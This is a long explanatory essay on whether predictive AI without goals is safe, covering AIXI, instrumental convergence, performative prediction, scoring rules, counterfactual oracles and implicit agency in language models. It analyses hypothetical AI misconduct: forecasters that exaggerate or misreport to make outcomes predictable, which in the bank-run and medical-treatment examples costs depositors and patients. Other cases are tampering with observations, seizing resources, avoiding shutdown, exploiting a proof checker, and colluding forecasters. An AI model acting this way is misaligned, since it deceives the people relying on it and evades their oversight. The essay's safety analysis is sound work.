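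Inquiry needs some way of ranking questions, but the ranking can come from outside the machine. A large telescope follows a schedule drawn up by a committee of astronomers. A user can likewise give a machine a question, a set of data and an hour of computing time. The machine still has to decide which lines of thought to follow within that hour, but it can use a fixed rule to do so. Leonid Levin's universal search, a method from 1973, tries every possible program at once and gives shorter ones a larger share of the running time, without ever predicting what its choices will achieve.

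Such a rule is extremely wasteful, and a strong reasoner would do better to estimate which lines of thought are promising. This is instrumental reasoning, because the machine picks steps for their likely results. Its options might be limited to choosing which lemma to try next, or they might include renting more computers, running experiments and persuading people to help. The danger depends much more on which of these options the machine has than on whether it plans its own thinking.

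If operators always open the gate when the river is high, a machine that watches but does not experiment may never learn what would happen if they left it shut. It could read about cases elsewhere, or people could ask it which test would best separate two theories, then run the test themselves. A machine without goals might therefore make discoveries more slowly than one that ran its own laboratory, especially where nobody has yet done the right experiment.

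### Prediction without choice in a formal model

AIXI, a mathematical model that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, clearly shows the separation between knowing and choosing. It is an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and it belongs to a theory called Universal AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, treats that theory as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

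AIXI forecasts with a version of Solomonoff induction, a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Imagine that everything observed so far is a string of zeros and ones, *x*. Solomonoff's method considers every computer program whose output begins with *x* and gives each program *p* a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length ℓ(*p*). The total weight is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

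and the predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), up to a technical correction for programs that stop producing output. Suppose that only two programs fit the data. One is 10 bits long and outputs 0 next, while the other is 12 bits long and outputs 1. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the method gives 0 a probability of 0.8. If a 1 arrives, the shorter program drops out.

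Solomonoff proved that this method learns well. If the data come from a process that a computer could simulate, even one involving chance, the method's total expected squared error stays finite over an endless sequence of predictions. The bound is proportional to the length of the shortest program that describes the process. The method has no utility function and makes no choices.

AIXI adds rewards and a search over actions. At each step it considers the possible courses of action up to some future date, forecasts the observations and rewards that would follow from each, and takes the action that begins the best course. In simplified form,

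chosen action = the a that maximizes Σ (total reward) × P(observations and rewards | a)

where the sum runs over possible futures and P comes from the Solomonoff-style predictor. Without the rewards and the search, the predictor still forecasts. Without the predictor, the search cannot compare actions. Acting well depends on predicting well, but predicting well does not depend on acting.

Solomonoff's predictor shows that excellent updating can exist without goals, at least in principle. It shows less about inquiry, because it takes data as they arrive and considers infinitely many programs, so it never faces the difficult part, which is deciding what to examine and when to stop thinking. No real computer can run it. A practical machine has to make those decisions, and AIXI does not prove that it can make them brilliantly while all its rankings of questions come from outside.

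### Training for accuracy and acting for accuracy

People often describe a predictor as "trying" to be accurate. For a typical trained predictor, it is more exact to say that the training program adjusts it. Given a fixed set of questions *x*ᵢ with known answers *y*ᵢ, training looks for internal settings θ that make the total error small:

minimize over θ: Σ error(prediction_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The answers in the data stay the same whatever the model outputs. A system that acts in order to be accurate faces a different problem. It chooses actions *a* to reduce the errors it expects to make from now on:

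minimize over a: E[Σ future errors | a]

An AI's actions can affect both which questions it faces and what the answers are. To make its predictions more accurate, it might install a better river gauge. It might also dam the river, because water levels in a dry valley are easy to predict, or stop people from replacing the AI with a less accurate system.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined agents modelled on AIXI with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. An agent that wanted to predict its next observation correctly would use the box to make its observations trivial to predict, and would learn almost nothing about the world as a result.

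A system that wants to be accurate and one that has no such goal could score equally well on the same fixed data. Being accurate doesn't by definition require wanting to be, so whether ordinary training might produce a system with that goal depends on how learning works.

### Knowledge as a final goal

If knowledge is a machine's final goal, the paperclip argument applies again. In 2012 Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Pi has infinitely many digits, and more hardware would let the machine calculate more of them. He thought such an agent would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. If it predicted that it could calculate more digits with humanity gone, it would turn against people even after years of cooperation.

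Sharadin disputes the general argument behind this example. He accepts that agents have a reason to do whatever promotes their goals. But he argues that neither of two philosophical accounts of what it is to "promote" a goal, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports the claim that extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. Even if he is right about that general claim, the case of pi could still hold, because the link between hardware and success is unusually direct there.

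The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had suggested a similar story, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig retell in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely linked to how prime numbers are distributed, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a larger version from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI converts the solar system into computing hardware.

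On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the right statement, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. One of these programs checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

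thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's own account of the work. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the search to a similar situation in the full problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages.

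The problem in Minsky's story was solved without any seizure of the Earth's resources, which refutes any assumption that this theorem needed a planet's worth of computers. The proof also shows that an AI can contribute to mathematics of the highest order while a person chooses the problem and steers the work. It doesn't show what would happen if an AI had unlimited means and cared about nothing except the proof. Claude was not in that position, and Alpöge could have stopped or redirected the project at any time. The proof also isn't a success for a pure predictor, since people were using Claude to pursue a goal.

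An agent with only that goal might have behaved differently even though the proof was within reach. Before finding it, the agent wouldn't have known how much computing power it needed, and extra computers would have improved its chances. It would have had more reason to take existing machines if it wanted the proof as soon as possible, since a patient agent could wait for cheaper ones. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year, so a $1 billion computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

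The agent might not stop after finding a proof either. If it wanted to be as certain as possible that the hypothesis was true, it could always build another checker. The mathematicians had other interests, and once several checkers agreed, they turned to understanding the argument. An agent whose goal is to make a checker accept a proof could also succeed by exploiting a bug in the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes people worrying about this as AI agents began to write larger proofs. Breitner has not seen an agent try it without being told to, but he built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

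Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would be deadly, drew a different warning from the result. According to Understanding AI, he called the Riemann hypothesis the warning sign that people had named in advance, and compared the proof to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. His warning is about how capable AI has become and what the same methods might soon do, so it could be right even though this proof came about without the behaviour in Minsky's story.

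### Knowledge-seeking agents and "truth-seeking" AI

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau worked out what an agent that seeks only knowledge would do. He replaced AIXI's external reward with a preference for observations that the agent considers improbable, because in a deterministic world these rule out the most hypotheses. The resulting agent, which he described as halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI, explores its world as fully as it can.

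In a world with real randomness, such an agent could spend forever watching coin tosses, which are always somewhat surprising. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter fixed this in a 2013 paper by having the agent value changes in its beliefs about how the world works. A fair coin soon stops producing such changes. They proved that their agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids traps it could never escape. It also gains nothing from a delusion box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has made up.

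These are attractive qualities in a scientist, but an agent that avoids permanent traps would presumably also avoid being switched off for good. The agent also gives no weight to avoiding harm. If it didn't know what would happen to a city without water, and expected to learn more from cutting off the water than from anything else, it would have a reason to do so. Human scientists are curious about many things they would never test, because they care about other things too.

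Elon Musk has proposed making AI safe by making it curious. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he wanted to build a maximally truth-seeking AI that would try to understand the universe. He thought it would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. That July he announced xAI, a company whose stated aim was to understand the true nature of the universe.

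This reasoning has some merit. An extinct species is much harder to study than a living one, so a curious machine might protect humanity much as a biologist protects a rare forest. But the writer Scott Alexander pointed out in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that interest does not guarantee kind treatment. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then returned to experiments such as measuring how long rats would struggle before they drowned.

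Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly object in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that even if humans are interesting, they are unlikely to be the most efficient way to turn matter into knowledge, so an AI that cared only about understanding the universe would have better uses for the matter in human bodies. They add that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires its designers intend. If an AI kept a few thousand people for study, Musk's prediction that humans survive would be correct, but humanity would have permanently lost control of its future, which also counts as an existential catastrophe.

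"Truth-seeking" can also describe an AI that gives accurate answers and does not flatter its users. It is reasonable to want such an AI, which need not have any desire to understand the universe. But Musk's argument would not apply to it, because it would not find humans interesting.

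## Predictions that change what they predict

An AI that gives accurate answers and has no curiosity of its own can still change the world, because people act on what it tells them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two kinds of hospital software. One estimates how likely a patient is to die. If the estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, so the forecast helps to make itself true. The other estimates how likely a patient is to return to hospital soon after going home. A high estimate can prompt extra care that keeps the patient out of hospital, which helps to make the forecast false.

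Researchers call a prediction that affects its own outcome a performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that shows drivers the fastest road out of a concert, which becomes slow because everyone takes it. The flood forecast is performative too, because when it gives a probability of 0.3, the river authority opens the relief gate and the valley stays dry.

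None of these effects requires the machine to have a goal. A forecaster graded on its accuracy poses a further danger, because it may be able to score better by changing an event than by describing it.

### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who announces probability *p* scores ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best possible score is zero. A forecaster who announces 0.9 scores −0.105 if the event happens and −2.303 if it doesn't.

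If the forecaster believes the probability is *q*, the expected score is

q·ln p + (1 − q)·ln(1 − p)

The expected score is highest when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is true only if *p* equals *q*. For a flood with a probability of 0.3, announcing 0.3 gives an expected score of −0.611, announcing 0.5 gives −0.693, and announcing 0.05 gives −0.935. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if an honest forecast always has a higher expected score than any other forecast. Another strictly proper rule is the Brier score, −(p − y)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

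Engineers use these formulas to train AI. The logarithmic rule is standard for base language models, and several groups now use the Brier score to reward language models for predicting world events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies this score to a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), one model of that size matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated.

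Honest forecasting is the best strategy under these rules only if announcing the forecast doesn't change *q*. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. Later work often left it unstated. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes how to train forecasting agents, lists two ways for an agent to improve its score: finding relevant information and turning it into accurate probabilities. A forecaster that can influence the event can also improve its score by making the event easier to predict.

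The expected Brier score shows how this works, because it splits into two parts:

expected score = −q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The quantity *q*(1 − *q*) measures how uncertain the event is. It is largest when *q* is 0.5 and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. The quantity (*p* − *q*)² measures how wrong the forecast is. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the error. If the announcement moves *q*, the forecaster can also reduce the uncertainty, and may gain by accepting a small error to do so.

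### A newspaper predicts a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI announces the probability *p* that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

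If the AI announces 0.5, for example, the true probability is 0.476. A fixed point is a forecast that is accurate once the AI announces it, so that f(p) = p. This function has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. All three forecasts are honest, but announcing 0.1 leaves the bank fairly safe, while announcing 0.9 makes its collapse very likely.

Applying the logarithmic rule to this function gives these expected scores. The top and bottom rows show the best-scoring forecasts at the low and high ends of the range.

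| Announced probability | True probability of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 0.086 | −0.301 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.325 |
| 0.973 | 0.937 | −0.252 |

A forecaster that maximizes its score announces a probability of about 0.97 that there will be a run on the bank. This exaggerates the danger, but it frightens enough readers to make a run about 94% likely, and a nearly certain run is easier to predict. The honest forecast of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.325, all of it from real uncertainty about whether a run will happen. At 0.973, that uncertainty contributes 0.234 and the forecast's inaccuracy adds only 0.018, for a total of about 0.25.

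The AI could have honestly announced 0.1, leaving the bank with a 90% chance of avoiding a run. The scoring rule has no term for the depositors' savings, but it doesn't reward runs in themselves either. If readers' reactions were the mirror image of these, the best-scoring forecast would protect the bank.

Now suppose that the newspaper never rewards the AI for its influence and only corrects each forecast to match the probability that the last one produced. A forecast of 0.7 leads to a true probability of 0.718, so the next forecast is 0.718, and the series climbs towards 0.9. If the first forecast is 0.5, the series falls towards 0.1. The forecasts become accurate in both cases, but the bank's chance of failing depends on where they started.

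### How often the best forecast is dishonest

The bank run is an example of a general problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which a dishonest forecast scores better than the only honest one, even though the public's reaction dampens the forecast's influence. They also show that if the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. A slight exaggeration can improve the score because the penalty for error grows with the square of the error, while the gain from making the outcome more predictable grows in direct proportion.

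The size of the error depends on the forecast's influence. For the Brier score and two outcomes, their bound limits the error to the strength of that influence multiplied by the distance between the forecast and 50%. Suppose that each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true probability by 0.2 points, and that the honest forecast is 80%. The best-scoring forecast is then 90%, which raises the true probability from 80% to 82% but still overstates it by eight percentage points.

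For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a specially designed rule can make this error as small as anyone likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast influences the event. However, the stakes must vary enormously. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. An AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes were low. The rule would also still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point, regardless of the effect on the bank.

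With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can achieve this. A forecaster can misstate the probabilities in a direction that barely affects its score, and the public's reaction to the misstatement can make the outcome more predictable. When the forecast has only a small influence on the outcome, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence. This limitation is serious because few important questions have only two possible answers.

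To estimate typical errors, the researchers simulated questions with five outcomes and 1,000 randomly chosen linear reactions to the forecast, of which 948 produced a result in time. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, and in half of the cases it was between 0.04 and 0.14. But randomly chosen reactions are a poor guide to how strongly real people respond to a forecast, so these results show only that the errors need not be negligible.

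### A lie that nobody tests

A forecaster can also gain by influencing which option someone chooses. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses an example that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2010. In a medical version, treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. A doctor asks an AI for both probabilities, gives the patient whichever treatment looks better, and scores the AI's forecast for that treatment with the logarithmic rule.

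If the AI is honest, the doctor chooses A, and the AI's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.693. If it claims that A cures only 20% of patients and is honest about B, the doctor chooses B. The patient's chance of a cure then falls from 50% to 25%, while the AI's expected score rises to 0.25·ln 0.25 + 0.75·ln 0.75 = −0.562. The score is higher because a treatment that usually fails is more predictable than one that works half the time.

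Checking the AI's record would not reveal the problem, because its forecast for B is exactly right and nobody receives A, so its false claim about A is never tested. Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem arises for any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, if there is one forecaster and the decision-maker always chooses the option that looks best.

### Why an incentive may have no effect

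The bank and treatment examples assume a forecaster that chooses whatever scores best, but a trained model might not work like that. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve a system's performance, revealed if the training method would tend to teach that behaviour, and pursued if the system actually behaves that way.

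If the newspaper trains its AI by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps, each outcome moves the forecast slightly. When the AI announces a 0.7 chance of a run, training raises the forecast if a run follows and lowers it if one doesn't. Each adjustment is calculated with the outcome held fixed, so it doesn't account for how a different forecast would have changed that outcome. The upward and downward adjustments balance at an honest fixed point. But if the newspaper instead tries many forecasts, watches what follows each, and keeps the one with the best average score under the same scoring rule, it will arrive at about 0.97.

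Oesterheld and colleagues show that this difference depends on where the training method takes the derivative. They warn that some reinforcement learning methods can find the score-maximizing forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this forecast is usually much harder to find than a stable one, because the system must learn how forecasts it has not made would affect the world.

Reinforcement learning on real events, as currently practiced, is less alarming than it may sound. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a language model searches for evidence about open questions and receives a reward based on the Brier score once the answers are known. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training reinforces the ones that score better than the rest. All the attempts are scored against the same outcome, so one can beat the others only by being closer to what happened. Even if someone had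 published one of these forecasts and it had changed the outcome, it would get no special credit for that.

Hudson lists four ways in which the incentive could still take effect:

- A model may search through possible forecasts and choose one by its expected score. Its designers might have built this search, or it might be an inner optimizer, a planning process that emerged during training.
- Something other than gradient descent may select between models. Companies might keep buying the forecaster with the best record, for instance, without asking how it got that record.
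- A model trained only on the past may behave differently when it realises that its forecasts can influence events.
- Developers may build future systems by a method that does not rely on gradient descent at all.

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of selection using tasks so simple that any system able to learn the incentive should act on it. In one task, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often accepted a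 larger error in one round to make the next round easier.

In another task, a learner could cooperate or defect against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more immediately but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should have defected. Population-based training often produced cooperation anyway. So did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, even without a population. In three of five runs, the Q-learning learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It rarely changed its move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, which raised its current reward. This made cooperating seem to bring more immediate reward than it did. Setting the learner to maximize only immediate reward was therefore not enough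 to make it ignore future rewards.

The researchers also simulated a news service that predicts which articles people will click. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and shifted the mix of readers faster. This effect appeared only in systems with an accuracy above 60%, so a test on less accurate systems would have missed it. The researchers tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own influence. This largely solved the problem in the simple tasks but failed in the news simulation.

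The researchers deliberately provided a way to cheat in these toy environments. The results are good evidence that a training method can change behaviour even when the scoring rule stays the same, but we can't use them to reliably estimate how often this happens in real systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents the safety case for LawZero's Scientist AI. That case relies on consequence invariance, which means that the training process never rewards or selects a model for what its answers cause.

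### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove the incentive even from an oracle that does maximize its reward. After the oracle answers a question, a random process occasionally hides the answer for good, which they call an erasure. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the hidden answer. Otherwise, the oracle's run ends with a reward of zero before anyone reads what it wrote. In symbols,

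reward = I × S

where *S* is the score from a proper rule, and *I* is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Answers that people read earn nothing, and answers that earn something have no readers to influence. The oracle's best policy is to describe what would happen if nobody saw its answer. They call this design a counterfactual oracle.

They tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Without a published forecast, the profits would range from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased, but not when they were published. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have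 been accurate after publication, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the training does not reward the network for giving it.

A prediction of what will happen if nobody acts on it would annoy an investor, but it is what people need from a warning. The river authority wants to know how likely a flood is if nobody acts, so that it can act. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly argues that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone heeded them.

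The design also doesn't require a reward or a goal. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) shows that a plain predictor of the next item in a sequence can be counterfactual in the same way.

The method has considerable practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from questions whose answers are erased, so people have to do without some of the answers they asked for. This is tolerable for questions about company profits, but it could mean hiding a warning about a pandemic until the pandemic had arrived. Asking a second oracle the same question doesn't help, because the first may then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. The automatic system must also be able to check the result, so if the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to give patients the treatment after the answer is erased.

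*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* disputes Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as both safe and useful, because other dangers of powerful predictors remain. Another post, *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, argues that an oracle blind to its own influence would be ideal but is unlikely to arise by default. How close a counterfactual oracle comes to this ideal depends on how the model represents the imaginary world in which nobody reads its answer, and its designers may not be able to control that representation.

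Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal is to let the oracle choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe, with a separate reward for each question. This works badly when naming an answer makes it come true. An oracle that must pick next week's best-performing share may pick the one investors will rush to buy once the oracle names it.

### Forecasts that depend on what people do

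Sometimes any forecast an AI gives will turn out wrong because people act on it. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large COVID-19 outbreak exceeds one-half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A high forecast will be wrong because distancing will prevent the outbreak, and a low one will be wrong because the government will do nothing and the outbreak will happen. Boeken and colleagues use this example to argue for conditional forecasts. The AI can predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and this forecast stays correct whatever the government decides.

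They prove that this approach works in general if the forecast affects the outcome only through the conditions it mentions, which is a strict requirement. Hudson imagines a forecaster who predicts how much a professor will enjoy each nearby restaurant. If the forecasts don't specify the dish, they can still affect what the professor orders, and so how good the lunch is. For the bank, a forecast conditional on government support would have to allow for the panic the forecast itself might cause.

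Conditional forecasts also don't remove the incentive to lie. In the treatment example, the AI gave conditional forecasts and gained by misreporting its forecast for the option the doctor then rejected. Boeken and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for ordinary scoring rules and offer two solutions.

One approach is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the chosen option turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. The AI would then recommend treatment A, because A cures more patients. But someone has to write down how good every outcome is, and the reward amounts to a utility function. People who wanted a predictor without goals would be training the AI to pursue a goal, and they would face the difficulty of choosing the right one.

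The other solution is to subtract the event's own uncertainty from the score, so that the forecaster gains nothing by steering people towards predictable events. The decision-maker has to estimate this uncertainty from repeated cases, with at least two observations of each option for the Brier score. This is feasible for a hospital with thousands of patients, but not for a government deciding whether to go to war.

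Yiling Chen and colleagues suggested in 2011 that the decision-maker could sometimes choose at random, so that any forecast might be tested. This would reward honesty, but only if the decision-maker were really willing to take every option occasionally, including the disastrous ones.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters and giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. If the event becomes easier to predict, all their scores rise equally, so no forecaster gains.

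Suppose that in the treatment example two AIs both report 20% for treatment A, and the doctor believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one AI switches to the honest figure of 50%, the doctor chooses A. The honest AI then has an expected score of −0.693, and the other has −0.916. Subtracting the other AI's score from each gives the honest AI +0.223 and its rival −0.223. The joint lie is therefore unstable, because either AI can raise its score by reporting honestly. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone, the forecasts for the best option are honest and the decision-maker chooses it. Among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one achieve that result, so honesty is unlikely to appear by accident.

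In a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models with a gradient that deliberately included their effect on the decision. Without the zero-sum rule, models became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker towards but worse at predicting the rest, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Both the predictions and the decision-maker's results kept improving when the rule was used. The rule also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

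The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters will have different information and make mistakes, and Hudson lists this case as future work. The proofs also assume that each forecaster cares only about its own score. Two AIs that shared another goal could agree to mislead the doctor and each accept a score of zero.

### From a bank run to an existential catastrophe

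Hudson mentions an extreme possibility from earlier work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one." The reasoning holds for a forecaster powerful enough to kill everyone and determined to maximize its score, but the results on scoring rules give little reason to expect such a forecaster.

A forecaster that returns only a number can affect the world only through how people react to it. The newspaper's AI can ruin a bank because depositors are easily frightened, but no forecast about the bank would make them kill each other. A system that writes long reports or designs machines has far more ways to influence people, and we can learn little from the formal results about how it would use them.

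Training also reinforces only what a model has already done. A model could learn to exaggerate, since exaggerated forecasts might repeatedly earn better scores, but it could not learn to cause human extinction this way, because the extinction would have to happen before training could reward it. To aim at extinction, the model would have to work out in advance that killing everyone would improve its score, and then act on that conclusion. That requires a planner with a goal, so this version of the danger is the paperclip argument with accuracy as the goal instead of paperclips.

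A slower route is more believable. If companies and governments keep choosing the forecasters with the best records, they may favour systems that make people's lives more uniform and easier to predict. In the simulated news service, the audience usually had only one type of reader left within a few hundred steps. A real society has many other influences, and a loss of variety would have to go much further before it permanently ruined that society's prospects. The result is therefore more a reason to watch for this effect than a forecast of disaster.

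The most serious case may require no incentive. Suppose the leaders of a nuclear-armed state trust an AI to forecast how likely a rival is to attack this month. If the forecast is 2%, they wait, and the rival stays calm. If it is 90%, they prepare to strike first, the rival notices, and war becomes about 90% likely. Both forecasts are then accurate, as 0.1 and 0.9 were for the bank. A perfectly calibrated AI with no goals could give either, and accuracy alone wouldn't favor the peaceful one. Real leaders have other sources of information and may distrust such a forecast, but the danger grows with the AI's reputation for being right.

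People can reduce this danger by asking what would follow from each of their options. The leaders could ask how likely war would be after each thing they might do or announce, rather than how likely it is, and then choose for themselves. A predictor whose training never selected it for its influence would have no reason to misreport what would follow from the options they reject. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concludes that oracles are not particularly safe but are strictly safer than general AIs that can act freely. That seems right for performative prediction, because an AI that can act freely could publish the same forecasts and also start the run on the bank by withdrawing money itself.

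## How goal-directed behaviour can arise in a system trained only to predict

A machine without goals has no reason to mislead its users. But training a network only to predict doesn't guarantee that it has no goals, because training makes it accurate without anyone specifying how it should reach its answers. Training can therefore produce goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified, which is called implicit agency. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats implicit agency as the root cause of the worry that capable AI will steer events in ways its developers and users don't intend.

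A predictor could become implicitly goal-directed by imitating people who have goals, or by developing an internal search process with its own aim. Some people argue, more theoretically, that an ideal predictor would give weight to hypotheses about other universes whose inhabitants want to influence its answers.

### Imitating people who have goals

People usually write for a purpose, and that purpose affects what they write. A seller wants to close a deal, and a defendant wants the jury to believe him. Developers train a base model only to predict the next word of such text, but a model that continues a negotiation well must somehow represent what each side wants.

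In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a short story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a senior job, but David has been quietly pursuing the same job, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. The model produced text that fits David's ambition because such stories tend to go that way, even though nobody trained it to be ambitious or disloyal.

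Base models also imitate people better than the assistants built from them do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well models match human behaviour before and after post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. The base model matched people better in almost every direct comparison.

A model can pick up goals from stories about AI in the same way. In one test, researchers wrote the start of a sentence in Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and let the model finish it. The model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's post-training encouraged this goal. The model was more likely imitating the large amount of writing, including Bostrom's warning, in which a rogue AI wants to make paperclips.

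Plain descriptions can have a similar effect. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of such answers.

### Predicting an agent and being one

The best objection to the imitation argument is that an imitated goal belongs to a character and not to the model. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. People who hold this view describe a language model as a simulator or role-player. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an operating system, or to the laws of physics, which govern what people do without having any plans for them. Anthropic's *Persona Selection Model*, a summary of their work, calls a base model's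 performance as an assistant "pure roleplay".

The flood forecast shows how a model could write text that serves a goal without having that goal itself. Suppose the evidence supports a flood probability of 0.3. If the prompt is the opening of a saboteur's letter to the river authority, a good text predictor will continue it with a low figure such as 0.05, because a saboteur would write that. If the prompt is the opening of an honest engineer's report, the same model will give 0.3. A model that had the flood as its own goal would have a reason to give 0.05 in both documents.

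Base models seem too inconsistent to have goals of their own. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) notes that they "behave erratically" without further training. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a base model treats an instruction as text to complete rather than a command to follow. The goals it appears to have therefore change with the text it is given.

This objection is probably right about most base models, but that offers limited protection against harm. If a program executes whatever the model writes, a theft the model writes while playing a role still moves real money. Imitation can also make a forecast unreliable, even if the model isn't connected to other software. When asked about flood risk, a text predictor estimates what a person would write in reply rather than what will happen, and the person it imitates may have a stake in the answer. LawZero's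 Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by treating most text as a record of what someone claimed.

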